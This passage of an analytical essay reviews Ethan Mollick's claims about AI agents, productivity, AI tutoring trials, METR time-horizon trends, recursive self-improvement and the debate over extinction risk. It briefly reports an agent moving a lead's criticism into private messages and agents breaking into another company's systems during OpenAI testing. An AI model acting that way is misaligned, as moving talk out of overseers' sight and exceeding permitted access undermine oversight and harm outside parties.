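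In another incident, an engineering lead used a team channel to tell the agent to stop talking. The agent sent the lead a private message asking to take that kind of feedback "offline". Mollick calls this surprisingly human, but the developers had told the agent to be friendly and social, and had designed it to move derailing conversations out of group chats. The message may simply have resulted from that design.

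Mollick also says the agent got a lot of work done. The study is weak evidence for this, because Qadri and colleagues set out to learn how people react to such an agent, not to evaluate it as a product. Some of the authors had built the agent, though a separate group ran the interviews and analysis.

The ten- to hundredfold gains that executives describe to Mollick are hard to check. There are some measurements for programming, but they differ. In June 2026, Mollick cited a study suggesting that coding agents had led developers to write seventeen times more code, and a report from Anthropic that each of its developers was shipping eight times more. A reader who had worked in software development objected that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity unless someone reviews the code and cuts the bloat.

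*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in activity when open-source projects adopted AI, and no broad decline in code quality. The monthly average of saved code changes per project fell from 19.2 before adoption to 7.7 afterwards. But the change in trend after adoption was not statistically significant, so AI may not have caused the fall.

The executives could still be right about their best teams. If five teams of three in a company of 10,000 people became ten times as productive while everyone else stayed the same, the company's output would rise by only about 1.4%. If those teams became a hundred times as productive, it would rise by about 15%. But executives probably remember their most successful teams best, so the hundredfold figure deserves a lot of doubt.

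### From homework to tutoring

Deep knowledge takes years of effort, which AI makes it easy for students to skip. In *The Homework Apocalypse* (July 2023), Mollick warned teachers that AI could write essays, summarize readings and solve many problem sets. No tool could reliably detect AI-generated work, and detectors often wrongly flagged innocent students, especially non-native English speakers.

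Homework was losing its value before ChatGPT. Mollick cited a study of college courses in which doing the homework improved test grades for 86% of students in 2008 but only 45% in 2017, when over half were looking up answers online. He suggested in-class essays as a stopgap. In the long run he preferred "flipped" classrooms, where students watch lessons or use an AI tutor at home and practice in class. In his own classes he required AI and held students responsible for its errors. This worked well with GPT-3.5, which made mistakes so often that students had to check its work, but GPT-4's mistakes were harder to spot.

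By 2025 people were asking Mollick whether AI damages the brain. Much of the alarm came from a small MIT Media Lab study in which students who wrote essays with ChatGPT remembered less about them. Four months later, nine of those students wrote again without ChatGPT and did worse than students who had originally written without it. In *Against "Brain Damage"* (2025), Mollick rejected the idea that AI damages the brain but agreed that students learn less when AI does their thinking. He argued that AI can help students a lot when used as a tutor under a teacher's guidance.

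The best test of this argument is a randomized trial in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani of Wharton and colleagues. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced math in three groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group had a chat interface similar to ChatGPT. Another had a tutor version, with input from teachers, that gave hints rather than answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All three groups then took a test without AI.

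KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group but scored 17% worse on the test. They also thought they were learning more. The tutor version raised practice results by 127% and, according to Mollick, eliminated the drop in test scores, but the tutored students did no better on the test than those who'd had no AI.

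A later trial by many of the same researchers did find a gain. Mollick's May 2026 post *Choosing to Stay Human* describes the trial, which took place in a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools. Students whose AI tutor chose a personalized sequence of problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Mollick adds that some estimates equate this gain with six to nine months of schooling, which makes a modest effect sound large.

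Students may not choose the helpful kind of AI themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which students who could use an AI tutor whenever they liked improved less than half as much as the comparison group. Bastani compares such a tutor to a jar of cookies in the kitchen. Adults can have the same problem at work. Mollick cites a small Anthropic study in which programmers who let AI do a new task couldn't answer questions about it afterwards, while those who asked for explanations mostly could.

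Mollick also cites studies with better results. A World Bank trial in Nigeria used a GPT-4 tutor, with guidance from teachers, in a six-week after-school program. The program had more than twice the effect of some of the best interventions in education. But the control group got no extra teaching, so part of the gain may have come from the extra teaching rather than the AI. In a large Harvard physics class, students learned more from a carefully prompted AI tutor than from active-learning classes, a tougher comparison than no extra teaching. In a very large programming class at Stanford, using ChatGPT led to higher exam grades.

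The Nigerian result fits Mollick's emphasis on teachers, and the Harvard result fits his emphasis on good prompts. Students working alone may have neither a teacher nor a good prompt, and most AI models give the answer by default instead of teaching.

John Warner, a writer and former writing teacher, has a more basic objection. In December 2022 he argued that if ChatGPT was good at the essays schools assign, perhaps those essays weren't worth writing, as Bruff reports in *Generative AI and writing*. According to HEPI's book review *How can I know what I think*, Warner also holds that writing is meant to be read, so it is wrong to have a machine that cannot read respond to it. This conflicts with Mollick's advice, since *The Homework Apocalypse* includes a prompt that has AI give students feedback on their essays. In a comment on his own newsletter, The Biblioracle Recommends, Warner adds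 that people who promote AI as a solution want to avoid dealing with schools' structural problems.

In *Choosing to Stay Human*, which Warner was criticizing, Mollick concedes that using AI by default can keep people from learning to write, and says his own style came from good teachers, rewrites and mean online comments. But he thinks that AI can help people who struggle to get their ideas across, and that "writing may not be thinking for everyone". In a later post, *Agreement on the Essential Human Capacities in the Age of AI* (2026), Warner stressed what they agree on.

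For students, Warner has the stronger case. The gains at Harvard, Stanford and the Taipei schools were in physics and programming, so they don't show that AI feedback makes anyone a better writer. Students who struggle with writing also need the practice most. Mollick's point is more convincing for adults who just need to send a clear email.

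## How fast AI is improving and which dangers deserve attention

Advice about AI goes out of date quickly, and Mollick has had to take back part of what he wrote about managing agents. *Co-Intelligence* gave readers a rule to prepare them for this: "This is the worst AI you will ever use." Mollick counts 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release. Anyone can download many of them, and nineteen can run on a modern smartphone, so even if every AI company closed tomorrow, people would still have better AI than the model he had in mind when he wrote the book.

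The rule doesn't show how fast AI is improving. It would hold if AI doubled in ability every month or if it never improved again, because in the second case today's AI would be both the worst and the best. The rule also doesn't guarantee that an individual user will keep access to a good model, since a company can withdraw the model or raise its price.

### The progress figures

In his October 2026 post of charts, Mollick wrote that AI could do a four-minute task in 2024 and 17 hours of human work by April 2026, after eight doublings. Doubling four minutes eight times gives 1,024 minutes, or just over 17 hours. He counts the doublings from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which makes one about every four and a half months. The price of a correct answer on a set of questions that regularly stump graduate students also fell 750-fold, from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent.

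The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* minutes, the model's chance of success is roughly

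1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's "time horizon". When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. A horizon of 17 hours therefore means that the model is as likely to fail as to succeed on a task that takes a person 17 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 17 hours, and it is usually several times faster than a person.

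GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't have a 50% chance on every task of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, a jagged frontier that the single number doesn't show.

By spring 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Mollick's figure of 17 hours is just above that limit.

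The gap in METR's measurements ended on November 20, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, 17 hours in April would become about 45 hours in September, when Mollick was trying out GPT-6 Astra, so the new figure fits the old trend. Mollick also wrote in his post that other studies suggested 17 *weeks* of work or more, which is far above what METR found a month later.

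The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 17-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 7 to 39 hours. The doublings also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The first three of Mollick's eight doublings were therefore easy, and the later ones were the larger advance.

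Even specialists have trouble predicting the pace. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, so Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess was much too conservative.

A long horizon on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work, though. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam extrapolates the trend to 26.7 hours for September at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because Naam projected the 26.7 hours from other benchmark scores and the two sets of tasks differ. But even a tenfold error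 would leave a large gap.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's newest tests, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential improvement Mollick describes is well supported for self-contained tasks that a computer can check, but the evidence is much weaker for messy work that takes judgment.

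### Four futures

*Co-Intelligence* describes four possible futures. In the first, AI stops improving. In the second, it improves slowly, and in the third, it keeps improving exponentially. In the fourth, it matches people at nearly everything and then becomes far more capable than any person.

The third future best describes the 30 months after the book, and the first two did not happen. If the horizon had grown by 20% a year, for example, four minutes would have become about seven minutes in three years. Growth could still slow later, since every exponential ends at some point, but METR's data show no sign of a slowdown so far.

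The fourth is still open, and it depends largely on whether AI can speed up AI research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one with little human help. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal evidence in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. They saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz estimates that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation.

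Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A doubling of speed isn't a runaway process. If models still can't design a useful evaluation, people will have to keep making some of the research decisions, and those decisions could become the bottleneck. Mollick's own verdict of Jagged AGI is also well short of the fourth future.

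### The capability overhang

AI could change a great deal even if models stopped improving tomorrow. Mollick uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what current models can do and what nearly everyone does with them. In September 2026, he wrote that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already enough to transform large sections of the economy. He objected to "a sole focus on future AIs" because it overlooks what people could do, for good or ill, with the models they already have.

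In one of his examples, Mollick had GPT-6 Astra turn Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D action game. The model had to decide what every place and monster looked like. He made this and several other projects with a fraction of the usage his ChatGPT account allows.

The examples show that the overhang exists but not how large it is. Mollick says the models can "reliably" do weeks of human work if someone guides them properly, and that guidance matters a lot. The models METR tests get one prompt and no help, while Mollick picked projects he understood and sent back work he disliked. Bottlenecks also prevent people from using some of the unused ability for now.

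Still, the argument holds even if AI can't work reliably for weeks. Most companies have yet to reorganize around models that are a year old, so they could change for years even if AI stopped improving. Harm could also grow without further progress, since criminals and careless companies haven't yet made full use of existing models either.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other dangers?

The overhang leads Mollick to a complaint about the public debate. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed him for the news site Axios that November. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

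1. The possibility that AI could wipe out humanity deserves worry.
2. Talk of it takes attention from other harms. If the panic is all about extinction, people won't be able to discuss anything else.
3. Those other harms, such as lost jobs and damaged schools, are already on their way, and people can still choose how AI affects work and education.
4. So policy should encourage companies to use AI to augment workers rather than replace them.

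The first premise is common ground. The tutoring trials give some support to the third, since the design of the AI tutor greatly affected what students learned. It is harder to support for jobs. When Mills asked whether CEOs under pressure for profits would choose augmentation, Mollick replied that most of those he talks to don't want pure automation, because firing everyone gives a company no competitive advantage. But CEOs have reason to tell a management professor this whatever they plan, and a company can cut many jobs without automating everything.

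The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the second premise in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments included 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines covered AI's existential risks, another's covered immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

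The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result supports Mollick's view. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

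The experiments are evidence against the idea that a frightening story makes readers worry less about other things. But Mollick's complaint is partly about the attention of journalists and governments. Even if people can worry about two things at once, a legislative hearing has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also did their research two years before the much louder warnings of 2026.

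So the second premise is unproven, and the simplest version of it is probably false. But Mollick's conclusion doesn't depend on it. If AI will soon affect jobs, and governments can influence how, they have reason to act whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

### The case for slowing down

The people most worried about catastrophe can reply, with good reason, that faster progress leaves less time to deal with every danger, including the ones Mollick stresses. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes the letter's warning that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, with effects that are hard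 to predict.

The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. They have to exist beforehand, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

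Amodei (2026) went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up. His list of risks includes serious economic disruption as well as loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, so he does not treat concern about jobs and concern about catastrophe as competing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI comes with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", but he opposes a general pause because he believes companies can build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first. He proposed laws with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside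 evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

Another argument is that some harms are harder to undo than others. A government that neglects job losses for two years can still compensate and retrain workers afterwards, at a high cost, but if it neglects the control of very capable AI for that long, it may be unable to correct the mistake. A fairly small probability of catastrophe could therefore justify giving that risk a large share of the attention, even if job losses are much more likely.

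Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. The leading company might well gain from rules that preserve the current ranking. This is a good reason to have governments write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Employees of Anthropic's rivals signed the letter too.

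### Where Mollick agrees

Mollick is closer to this side than the Axios headline suggests. In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick (2026) wrote that people's choices about how to use or constrain AI agents "will shape all of our futures", which is almost Amodei's position. He wrote the post in August 2026 about AI agents that broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them.

The incident also weakens the distinction Mollick drew in the Axios interview two months later. Loss of control is usually considered a future, existential danger, but here it happened on a small scale with models that already existed. Better limits on agents would help with both present accidents and larger ones later.

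In September, Mollick wrote that the people worried about AI's risks were not wrong, and that their concerns came down to how slowly human systems keep up with AI. Amodei would agree, but he also wants to slow the models, while Mollick mostly asks people and institutions to adapt. The progress figures support Amodei's position on this point. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so by the time a school district has spent a year writing its AI policy, few people will still use the models the policy was written for.
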